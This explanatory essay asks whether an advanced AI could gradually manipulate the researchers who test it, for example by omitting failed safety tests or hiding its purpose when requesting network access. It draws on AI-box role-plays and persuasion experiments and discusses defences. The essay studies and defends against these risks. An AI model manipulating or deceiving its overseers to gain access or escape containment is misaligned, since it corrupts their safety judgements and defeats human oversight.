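# Could an advanced AI manipulate its own researchers, and could psychological tests detect it?

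## What the worry is and the terms it needs

Some writers on AI safety argue that an advanced AI system could manipulate the people who build and test it. They suggest that, over weeks of ordinary conversation, the system could lead those people to do something harmful that they would have refused at the start, such as giving it access it should not have. A few of these writers propose regular psychological tests of the staff to check whether the system is swaying them. "Researcher" below means anyone at an AI system's developer or an outside evaluator who works directly with the system and whose decisions affect its training, testing, access or release.

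An invented case illustrates the worry. A researcher tests a new language model every working day for three months. In the first month she has the model summarise the logs of its own test runs, which fill thousands of lines. She checks the summaries against the logs and finds them accurate, so by the fourth week she checks only one in ten. In the second month some safety results look odd. The model suggests there is a bug in the testing software, and she finds one. The next time results look odd she asks the model first, and soon she is copying its interpretation of its own safety tests into her reports. In the third month the model says the tests would go faster if it could start them itself, which would require an account on the company's internal network. She approves the request that afternoon, although on her first day she would have passed it to the security team.

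The model could manipulate her this way without lying or being unusually eloquent. The same events could also be harmless, if a reliable tool earned its user's trust and then asked for something sensible. Whether the model manipulated her depends mainly on what the summaries left out and what the model would do with the account, neither of which she can easily see.

### Why researchers

A chatbot may harm a member of the public by misleading them, but that person usually has no power over it, whereas a researcher can change a model's training, sign off a safety test or widen the model's permissions. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) considered how to confine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most mental tasks, while its developers test it. They expected an unsafe system to try to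 manipulate the researchers into thinking it safe. They also noted that an action that releases the system, such as plugging in a cable, can look harmless, particularly to someone who does not know what it would do.

Researchers are also the first to work with a model, when the least is known about it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) explains that developers learn what a system can do and what its goals are mainly by testing it, so they cannot know beforehand that the testing is safe. Researchers also spend hours a day with the model, far more than most users do.

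Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2017 that because so few people need direct contact with an AGI, a developer can screen and train them carefully, but those few may then face "extremely clever trickery". They pictured a handful of specialists around a sealed machine, which fits badly with a company where most engineers use the newest model for daily work. In such a company, many people are exposed to the model, and only those who can approve access or release remain few.

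In *Take Precautionary Measures Against Superhuman AI Persuasion*, the forum writer Yitz (2025) argues that a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its developers, would target the AI researchers who might shut it off. One commenter replied that this holds only in a narrow range of situations, because the system would have to regard safety researchers as relevant to its survival. The invented case does not depend on whether an AI would single out researchers, because the researcher in it is simply the person who holds the permission.

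### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what a person believes, wants or does through communication. The most careful attempt to separate acceptable from unacceptable persuasion by AI is *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind. The paper first distinguishes persuasion, which a person can at least in theory resist, from coercion, which uses threats or incentives that a person cannot resist, and from exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances.

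They define an AI output as rational persuasion if it is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulation if it is equally likely to convince people but does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. One such bias is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Deception, which means inducing false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation. A system can also manipulate someone by playing on their fear or loyalty, without planting any false belief.

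El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a further distinction from the bioethics literature. Manipulation bypasses reason when the person never becomes aware of it, and counters reason when it stirs up a feeling that the person notices and that pulls against their own judgement. A researcher who feels pressured or guilty can mention it to a colleague. The invented researcher has no such feeling, so the bypassing form matters more here.

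These definitions classify an output by its likely effect on the reader, regardless of whether the system intended it. This is convenient because nobody knows how to determine whether a language model has intentions. But several other definitions make the influencer's aims central, and the verdict on one of the cases below depends on which kind of definition is used. El-Sayed and colleagues also admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Three months of daily work with a model would produce thousands of messages, probably of both kinds, and judging them as a whole would require determining which kind influenced the reader.

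### Where the system says nothing false

Suppose the model has run forty safety tests and failed three, and its summary accurately describes some of the passes but omits the failures. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that rational persuasion can do harm when the listener lacks information. For example, someone may be given good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal and have no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Most people would judge that advice differently if the adviser knew about the allergy. A summary implies that it includes everything important, so one that omits the failures misrepresents the results even if every sentence is true. The same facts under the heading "arguments for release" would not imply this and would be ordinary advocacy.

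Experimenters have had to draw this line in practice. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared people who talked with a model to people who read static information cards that also favoured one side. They used the cards as the baseline and looked for what the conversation added. A researcher who depends on a model's summaries is worse placed than the people who read the cards if she believes the summaries are complete.

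Flattery is harder to classify when it is sincere. Suppose the model truthfully tells the researcher that her test design is unusually careful. The praise is relevant evidence if she is deciding whether to reuse the design. But if it comes just before the request for a network account, it has no bearing on whether the account is safe, and any effect it has comes through liking or gratitude. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, this second use can count as manipulation if it is likely to damage her decision. They do not treat all emotion as a defect of reasoning, so the test has to be whether the feeling is relevant to the choice. Their definition does not require deciding whether the model is sincere, which is an odd word for a language model anyway.

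The definitions give different results for the third case. The model argues, correctly, that an account would speed up testing, but it wants the account for something else, which it does not mention. This looks like rational persuasion under El-Sayed and colleagues' wording, since the researcher received relevant facts and sound reasons. Akbulut and colleagues, who build on that work, add that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, so the model's argument does not qualify under their definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar usage among experts, who often use "manipulation" to mean influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. OpenAI lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among the rules for its own models' behaviour.

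The stricter reading suits this subject better. The researcher must decide whether the account would speed up the tests and whether granting it is wise. The argument proves only that it would speed up the tests. Whether granting it is wise depends on what the model would do with it, so the model's purpose is the most relevant fact. A hidden purpose is therefore a missing premise, like the three missing failures, and withholding it manipulates her if knowing it would have changed her decision. Akbulut and colleagues included a similar case in their experiments. In one condition, they gave the model a covert goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. They called the resulting changes in belief and behaviour "persuasive efficacy", because honest and manipulative messages might both have contributed.

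They also distinguish the harm done by the process of manipulation, which disrespects a person's reasoning even when the attempt fails, from the harm done by its outcome. When Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the same research to the public, it contrasted a model that gives facts and improves someone's health with one that uses fear and damages it. But honest methods and good results do not always go together. A developer worried about its own security cares mostly about the outcome, in this case the model getting an account it should not have, and an honest but mistaken argument can lead to that as surely as a manipulative one.

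### Gradual steering and the instant message

Superhuman persuasion means being clearly more persuasive than the best human persuaders. A system could have this ability without being superhuman at anything else, just as the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match but could only play chess. The worry about researchers doesn't strictly require superhuman persuasion. Babcock and colleagues thought in 2017 that a system with only human-level social skill could have many ways to escape by social engineering, the security term for tricking people into breaching their own defences.

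People who discuss superhuman persuasion often mean one of two things. One is gradual steering, in which many small influences over a long period lead a person to a decision they would have refused at the start. El-Sayed and colleagues give reasons to expect this from conversational systems. A chatbot can adjust to each reply, long conversations allow influence in steps too small to notice, and there are too many conversations for humans to review. Yitz argues that influence grows with time spent. His grandparents had publicly promised not to buy a timeshare, accepted a free holiday on condition that they spend a few hours with the salesman, and bought one. This is one family's story about a human persuader who had hours with them, but it shows that intelligence and a public promise did not protect two people.

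A commenter on the post objected that, as of mid-2025, some chatbots began every conversation with no memory of the last, and asked how such a system could run a campaign against anyone. Forgetting does make a plan tailored to one person much harder, and Babcock and colleagues had already listed it as a safeguard to stop a system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. But forgetting doesn't remove a constant bias. A model disposed to describe its own test results favorably will do so in every session, and the researcher's trust carries over from one session to the next.

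The other idea is a short message that immediately overwhelms a reader, as an optical illusion fools the eye. Babcock and colleagues mention speculation about text in log files that would "hack the brains" of the people who read it. They list this with other extreme possibilities, such as triggering unknown physics inside a processor, and treat ordinary software flaws as more pressing.

Screening means testing people before or during their work to find those who are at risk of manipulation or already affected by it. The proposals for screening concern gradual steering. A repeated test compares a person's result with their own earlier one, so it needs time between the first influence and the harmful decision. It can't catch someone who grants access a minute after reading a message, because the decision comes before the next test.

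### How the idea developed

The AI containment papers described the problem while such systems were still hypothetical. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues listed ways a system under test might escape control, including tampering with its test environment, copying itself to the internet, and convincing developers and operators "to do dangerous things". They called humans "quite vulnerable to manipulation" and pointed to role-play experiments in which a person playing the AI talked others into releasing it. They thought people should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system past some level of intelligence, and that past a higher level they should handle even its log files with great care.

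According to the 2017 guidelines, the surest measures, such as allowing a system only a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, would make it nearly useless to its developers, and the guidelines predicted that competing laboratories would not accept them. If people have to keep talking to the system, protection must come partly from them. For this the guidelines offered little beyond careful selection and training, and they said that countermeasures to the role-play strategies had "not yet been explored".

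*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intends it. It treats such persuasion as something that already happens, sometimes by accident. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check whether LaMDA, a conversational model, used discriminatory language. As he talked with the model, he began to suspect that it was sentient, and then decided that it was. His supervisor dismissed the claim and put him on leave, and he went public. Google had not built LaMDA to convince him of anything. Still, his beliefs changed step by step, as they would under gradual steering, and his job was to test the model. His employer could react easily because he announced his change of mind. The worrying case is a researcher who doesn't notice any change and so has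 nothing to report.

Developers then began to treat manipulation as a risk category, though they were mostly concerned about the public. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its models. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the concern as models so persuasive that they could change users' beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 participants from crowd-working platforms, which pay members of the public for small online tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that manipulation could help an AI system evade oversight, but it focuses mostly on people who misuse AI to manipulate others.

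The idea of testing staff reappeared on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk. In *Methods of defense against AGI manipulation* (2025), Markel Kori warned that an AI could gain control over the real world through "persuasion, manipulation, or long-term influence" on its operators, and included psychological testing among the defences. Yitz's post followed on 12 July and is as much about the risk of chatbots harming their users' sanity as about steering. A third post, on interventions against superhuman persuasion, appeared on 23 July. GreaterWrong's index of such posts, *AI Persuasion*, shows ten comments across the three, none of them on Kori's.

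## The argument that an AI could steer its researchers toward harm

Written out in steps, the argument that Babcock and colleagues, Kori and Yitz broadly share has six premises:

1. The system pursues something its developers would not approve.
2. People hold powers that it needs.
3. It can change their judgement enough to matter.
4. They and their colleagues do not notice in time.
5. It has to sway only a few people.
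6. What those people then do can lead to catastrophe.

Only the first premise is about the AI alone. The third is about both the AI and people, since a system's persuasiveness depends on who is listening, and the fourth is about how closely people watch one another. The second and fifth are about the organisation, which decides who may grant network access and how many signatures that takes. The sixth depends on the organisation and the outside world. A developer can weaken the second and fifth premises by changing its access rules, but it can't make the first or third false simply by deciding to.

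All six premises have to hold. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about 12 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for someone who gives each premise 90 per cent. Nobody has good figures for any of the premises, but these examples show why people who disagree only mildly about each one can disagree strongly about the conclusion.

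### What the system pursues and why it would need people

The first premise does not require malice. Babcock and colleagues imagine a system that is as capable as a very clever person and has only one objective, a high score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and reach a score of 2,147,483,647, the largest number the game's score field can hold. The software running the test may store scores in a larger field, so a system that broke out of the game might get a higher score. From there, with the same objective, it might reach the server, discover the internet and find other copies of the game with low scores.

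They expect many systems under test to share certain subgoals, whatever their final objectives. Such a system would probably try to tamper with its test environment, copy itself elsewhere, and pass its tests, even tests for a property it lacks. They concede that some kinds of motivation would not produce these subgoals, and a model that answers questions helpfully may have no objective that outlasts a conversation. But developers test a model partly because they don't know what kind of motivation it has. Passing the tests is the most important subgoal here because a researcher marks them. A system that pursued it would benefit from her good opinion even if it never tried to escape.

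The usual objection to the second premise is that a capable system would have easier options than persuasion. A commenter on Yitz's post said the worry applies only to a system that can plan a campaign of influence but can't act on its own, even though its developers have probably given it ample opportunity to act. AI agents have already broken into computers they weren't supposed to access.

*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, a July 2025 post on defences, partly accepts this argument. It says a mildly superhuman system could copy itself off its developer's servers by defeating the computer security or by persuading the people who run it. Developers train their models to be skilled programmers but do not train them to persuade. Human minds are also difficult targets because they differ from one another, behave unpredictably and reveal only part of their state.

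An AI that needs only a copy of itself on another computer may well find it easier to exploit a software flaw than to manipulate a person. But developers are working hard on computer security, since the same measures stop foreign governments from stealing their models, and each improvement makes manipulating people relatively more attractive. A break-in also can't convince a researcher that a model is safe, and it prompts an investigation once someone finds it, whereas a request that the right person approved usually does not.

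### Whether words can do that much

The economist Bryan Caplan denied the third premise in its most extreme form. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023, he said that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way". *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* opens with this remark, and its author mostly agrees. Ten common English words seem safe enough to him or her, but the author is uneasy about ten strings of arbitrary characters and much less confident about five seconds of unrestricted audio, roughly the time it takes to say ten words.

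Caplan was talking about one short message and an act that nearly everyone resists. The invented researcher reads thousands of messages and then approves a network account, an ordinary act. The post sets instant persuasion aside and assumes that influence has to be gradual. The range it describes has, at one end, a charming system that earns trust, reports selectively and later uses that trust to get around safeguards.

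A more serious objection is that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat at present, and that a misaligned AI could not easily rely on it. One writer on LessWrong defends this view, and research on ordinary human persuasion supports it. The effects that psychologists measure are mostly small. In the foot-in-the-door technique, a persuader gets agreement to a small request before making a larger one, much as in gradual steering. In analyses that pool many studies, the technique's average correlation with compliance is about 0.15 to 0.17, so it accounts for 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in whether people comply. Flattery reliably makes people like the flatterer, but is much less reliable at getting the flatterer a reward.

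These findings are good evidence against a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, but weaker evidence about researchers. Many of the studies involve brief contact between strangers, whereas a researcher may work with one model for months. The LessWrong sceptic also considers long-term dependence on chatbots the greater danger. People who refuse a salesman or a stranger can usually see what they are refusing, while a researcher who has stopped reading the logs has only the model's reports to judge by.

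Small effects can also add up. Suppose a researcher approves one unsafe request in a thousand, and the model's influence raises that to two in a thousand. Over 500 unsafe requests, if each decision is independent, the chance that at least one is approved rises from 39 to 63 per cent. These figures are invented, and they ignore that every refusal gives someone a reason to ask why the model keeps trying. Models may also become more persuasive. A system could learn from millions of conversations with people like its target, which no human could do, and in some experiments models have already been more persuasive than people with a financial reason to persuade.

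### The AI-box role-plays

Writers who defend the third premise often cite a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began playing in 2002. People kept telling him that developers could keep a dangerous AI on an isolated computer and refuse to release it. In the game, one person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper, who alone can let it out. They talk in a private text channel for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays him. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20, and both men let him out.

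The players in these two games had agreed on little more than secrecy and a minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards. The AI player may lie and manipulate but may not offer the gatekeeper any real-world reward. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. The release has to be deliberate. It doesn't count if the gatekeeper types the words by mistake, or accepts a blueprint or a limited internet connection that a real AI could use to escape. The AI player also decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs on the AI, so the gatekeeper is in much the same position as a researcher who relies on a model's account of its own safety tests.

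Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger stakes, after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped. The gatekeeper who let him out said he had meant to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could win against anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game, and he still favoured confining AI systems.

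Others then played the game, including the forum member Tuxedage, who reported two wins in 2013 in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. In the first, he was the gatekeeper and persuaded the AI player to stay in the box, which counted as conceding. In the second, he played the AI, and a gatekeeper called SoundLogic released him. He had changed the rules so that the gatekeeper had to read and consider each argument and could not do anything else during the game. He advised AI players to write a script beforehand, find out what would persuade the particular gatekeeper and appeal to emotion. Even so, he thought gatekeepers should win by default.

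Tuxedage lost his next two games. One was against Alexei, a forum member who had written that it was "not that hard to say no". That game lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. The stakes were $300 to play and $750 if Tuxedage won. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage put his record at three wins and three losses, apparently leaving out the game he won as gatekeeper. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015), a player called pinkgothic also described winning as the AI.

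In a more recent account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the forum writer Datawitch describes releasing a housemate called Ra, who played the AI. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to a person of roughly equal ability. They played from separate rooms for about four hours with no money at stake. Afterward, Datawitch was exhausted and still partly unable to believe the result.

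These players report eight releases in thirteen games, if Tuxedage's record covers only his games as the AI. The true success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many games went unreported. A gatekeeper who wins easily has little to write about, and one reader of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* admitted winning such a game without reporting it. Another reader offered to play gatekeeper at ten-to-one odds, staking at least $10,000, and predicted that nobody would accept.

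The gatekeepers were also volunteers with particular reasons to play. Yudkowsky accepted only people who advocated confinement and said they couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. SoundLogic played out of curiosity, because he couldn't think of any argument that might work on him. Gatekeepers like these may be less prepared than average if they can't imagine losing, or less determined to win if they are curious about the methods, so we can't infer much from them about a researcher who is doing her job.

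Few outsiders know what the players said, because the rules let them reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more. In a July 2002 email, Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would say the argument wouldn't have convinced them, and would go on believing they were immune. This is plausible, because an argument designed for one person may look weak to another. But secrecy also makes it hard to rule out other explanations, such as that the gatekeeper took a bribe or wanted to publicise the danger of AI. A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested that a trusted third party could read the transcript and answer only a few such questions. Someone read the log of the game between Tuxedage and SoundLogic and confirmed that it followed the rules. Publishing transcripts might also change what players say, since Datawitch said the conversation would probably have gone differently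 without the expectation of privacy.

The role-play makes release easier in some ways and harder in others than it would be in reality. The gatekeeper knows that no machine will escape, and giving in costs him some money at most. In three of the reported releases, it cost $20 or less. He is also alone, because the rules give him sole power and forbid him to consult friends. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers but said he had no time to run them. But the AI player is only human and has only a few hours. Datawitch asked readers to imagine resisting a far more capable opponent in eight-hour shifts every day. The rule that a release must be deliberate also makes the game harder for the AI player to win than the real task might be, since the invented researcher approves an account without deciding to let anything out.

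When someone asked SoundLogic whether he still thought it was right to release the AI, he answered that after some thought he did not. He said his state of mind had lasted too long to call a momentary lapse, and described it as a phase the other player had induced. If he is right, a person can make a decision under influence that they reject once the influence ends, and a colleague who questioned them a week later would find nothing wrong.

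Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". If the players reported honestly, the results show that a person can talk a forewarned gatekeeper into giving in. They can't show how often this would happen if the gatekeeper believed the danger was real. One reader of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* proposed prisons as a better comparison, since prisoners talk to guards all day and almost never get out. That is a fair reason to expect a low success rate for any single conversation. But researchers may rely on an AI to tell them whether its safeguards work, while guards don't rely on prisoners to check the locks.

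Other readers thought the game was out of date because companies now routinely connect their models to the internet. One reader replied that someone still reads a model's output beforehand and decides whether the model is fit to release, and that many of the people who do this would wrongly think they were immune to persuasion. Researchers today face a decision more like this one than the gatekeeper's.

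### Whether anyone would notice in time

*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* assumes the fourth premise, that neither people nor automated systems can easily detect manipulation, and adds that many more defences would be possible if this were wrong. It might be wrong, because a developer can record every word its model produces, which no security service can do with a human recruiter. Colleagues may also notice that someone has begun to approve things she used to question. In the invented case, however, every message looks like routine help and each change in her habits has a sensible explanation. To show that gradual influence can escape notice, researchers would need evidence from outside the invented case, and there is some evidence of this kind.

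A slow campaign is one way for an AI to avoid notice, but one objection is that a system without memory can't run one. This objection is weaker for chatbots that carry information from one conversation to the next, and even a model without that feature can find traces of earlier sessions in files, code comments and reports that the researcher gives it. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* recommends that advanced models keep no long-term memory of the people who first test them. It also proposes that a weaker model paraphrase those people's messages, because a model without memory might still recognize them by their style.

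The post also assumes that a researcher persuaded by a model does not acquire its ability to persuade others. Her colleagues then remain sound judges, and even one of them could make a large difference. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, people gave obviously wrong answers about a third of the time when everyone else in the room did, but only 5 to 10 per cent of the time when one other person dissented. But the colleagues may be using the same model. If they all read its summaries, the same omission misleads each of them separately, and the team can agree on a mistake without anyone persuading anyone else.

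### How many people it takes and what they can do

A developer can try to make the fifth premise false by requiring several people to approve a risky request. How much this helps depends on whether the approvers judge independently. Suppose each of three approvers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly saying yes. If they investigate separately, the chance that all three wrongly approve is one in a thousand. If they all rely on the first researcher's report, and she took it from the model, the chance stays close to 10 per cent.

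*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* mainly recommends that only designated staff talk to a newly trained model, and that these staff have no authority to write code for the developer's systems or change access permissions. If influence does not spread from person to person, the model could sway all of them and still gain no access. This separation protects the decision to release a model less well than it protects permissions, because someone with authority eventually has to act on what these staff report, and a well-meaning colleague's mistaken report could mislead that person even if the model never talks to them.

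People can also remove safeguards without anyone persuading them to. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may connect an isolated computer to something else just to get around a technical problem. If one tired engineer can do this alone, an AI needs to influence very few people, and only slightly, to get a safeguard removed.

The sixth premise, that an unwise approval leads to catastrophe, is the largest step in the argument. The researcher's company could close the account the next day, so the argument succeeds only if the action is hard to reverse or nobody tries to reverse it until it is too late. Actions that might be hard to reverse include copying a model to outside computers, releasing a dangerous model to the public, or letting it shape the training of its successor. A developer could reduce the risk by making it quick to withdraw a model, and *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*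 proposes that one person should be able to restore the previous version in under a minute. This wouldn't remove a copy on someone else's computer, and it works only if that person believes something is wrong.

### The version without a scheming system

The argument so far has mostly concerned a scheming system, one that works toward a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. In another version, training merely rewards a model for pleasing or convincing people. Developers commonly have people compare two answers, then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Suppose the raters compare a complete summary of some test results with a rosier one that omits a failure. They reject the rosier summary when they can check the results, but may prefer it when they can't. Training on their ratings would then teach the model to give complete summaries only when people can check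 them, even though nobody intended this.

*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* describes sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as common in language models. It also raises the suspicion, without definitive evidence, that some companies train their chatbots to prolong conversations. Yitz's post discussed chatbots that seemed to drive users toward psychosis. One commenter on the post thought this could happen without intent, if a chatbot simply matched the user's mood and played a vaguely defined character. Another wondered whether disturbed users might be easier to please. If so, training for approval could reward a model for making users disturbed as well as for adjusting its answers, even if the model had no plan to do so.

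This version can replace the first premise with a weaker one, that the system is rewarded for approval and the approved answer is sometimes false. It also does not require the system to need anything from people, as long as they rely on its output when making decisions. The fifth premise is no longer an obstacle, because the same tendency affects everyone who uses the model, including those who can grant access. The objections about easier routes and memory lose their force, because the system is not choosing between persuasion and hacking, and a constant bias does not require memory.

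The beginning of the argument is easier to believe if the model needs no intent to manipulate. The model must still change people's judgement enough to matter without their noticing. The step to catastrophe, however, is harder to believe, because unplanned influence is not directed at any particular decision. A researcher whom the model has flattered for three months may overrate her own test design, and nothing worse may follow. Serious harm would need a second fault, such as a dangerous ability that she overlooks because the model's reports have reassured her.

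The two versions would also leave different evidence. A scheming system would have reason to target the few people with useful permissions and to behave well whenever someone was checking. A model that had only learned to please would probably shift many people slightly in the same direction. A colleague might find that pattern by comparing a few dozen of the model's summaries with the original logs.

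## How persuasive current AI systems are

The argument's third premise is that a system can change people's judgement enough to matter. Experimenters can test a modest version of this by asking people for an opinion or a choice, letting them talk with a language model for a few minutes, and asking again. Three teams have done this on a fairly large scale or with unusually careful comparisons, and all found that a short conversation changes many answers.

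### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments in which 6,923 paid online participants held 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or one of several models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the researchers did not tell participants which. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or less. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, and the researchers measured persuasion as the change in agreement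 beyond that group's.

The human persuaders had time to prepare and an incentive to do well. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Another 87 persuaders were selected through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

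| Persuader | Average change in agreement (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The team also estimated each person's effect separately, since averages could hide a few very persuasive individuals. The best of the 275 people in the first two experiments fell 4 points short of the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

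The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a chat of about ten minutes, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher.

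Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the team surveyed the participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The fundraising chats had no detectable effect on a new £1 donation four and a half months later.

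### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing the conditions for both the AI and the debaters.

The researchers first coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

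When the team then limited the AI to human length and speed, about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

The team attributes the AI's persuasiveness to the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants were also poor at spotting inaccuracy, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

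The slowdown changed speed, length and number of claims at once, so it can't show which matters most. Making more claims might be more persuasive because each one adds a little, because one of them suits the listener, or because a long list looks like a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Models with a hidden goal

In those experiments, the partner argued openly for one side. Akbulut and colleagues instead tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with a goal hidden from participants. The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India, and each considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read one-sided information cards, a third talked for at least five exchanges with a model given only the hidden goal, and the rest talked with a model also instructed to use specific manipulative tactics.

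The following shares, calculated from the paper's participant counts, are for people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model and then switched.

| Subject | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Because the cards also persuade people, the models' total influence may be larger than the table shows. People's actions changed less than their opinions. In the investment task, 52 per cent of card readers staked part of a small bonus on their chosen fund, compared with 60 per cent of those who talked with one model and 62 per cent of those who talked with the other. In the policy task, more people agreed to sign a petition after talking with a model, but the increase in donations could be due to chance. Neither model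 detectably changed behaviour in the health task.

The team also used another language model to count eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model with only a hidden goal. These rates are rough because the judging model was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time on a set of difficult ones.

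When instructed to manipulate, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often, but it won over only slightly more opponents on public policy, 49 per cent instead of 46. That difference could be chance, although the instructions did help in the health task. Participants changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned some group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. Even so, a developer that searched a model's messages for manipulative phrases would learn little about whether the messages worked. The results also varied by subject and by country, with India differing from the UK and the US on most measures. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test in one setting is a poor guide to another. That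 matters for Google DeepMind, which has a safety threshold for harmful manipulation and published some of these results in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial that compared manipulative AI assistants with a neutral one. The 233 participants imagined being a user who faced three purchases or three emotional problems, and rated the options for each. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap fitness tracker that came with a costly subscription. One group discussed the options with a neutral version of GPT-4o. A second group's version had a hidden incentive to promote one harmful option, and a third group's version had the same incentive plus a list of psychological tactics. Each conversation had at least ten turns, and the study took each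 participant about an hour.

With the neutral assistant, participants moved to a harmful option in 28 per cent of the purchases and 13 per cent of the emotional problems. With the hidden incentive, they did so in 61 and 42 per cent. The list of tactics made almost no difference, at 60 and 41 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 36 per cent for purchases with the neutral assistant and 62 per cent with the incentive, so the incentive's effect on purchases may be somewhat smaller. These figures include people who switched from one harmful option to another, so they overstate how often the model talked someone out of a good choice.

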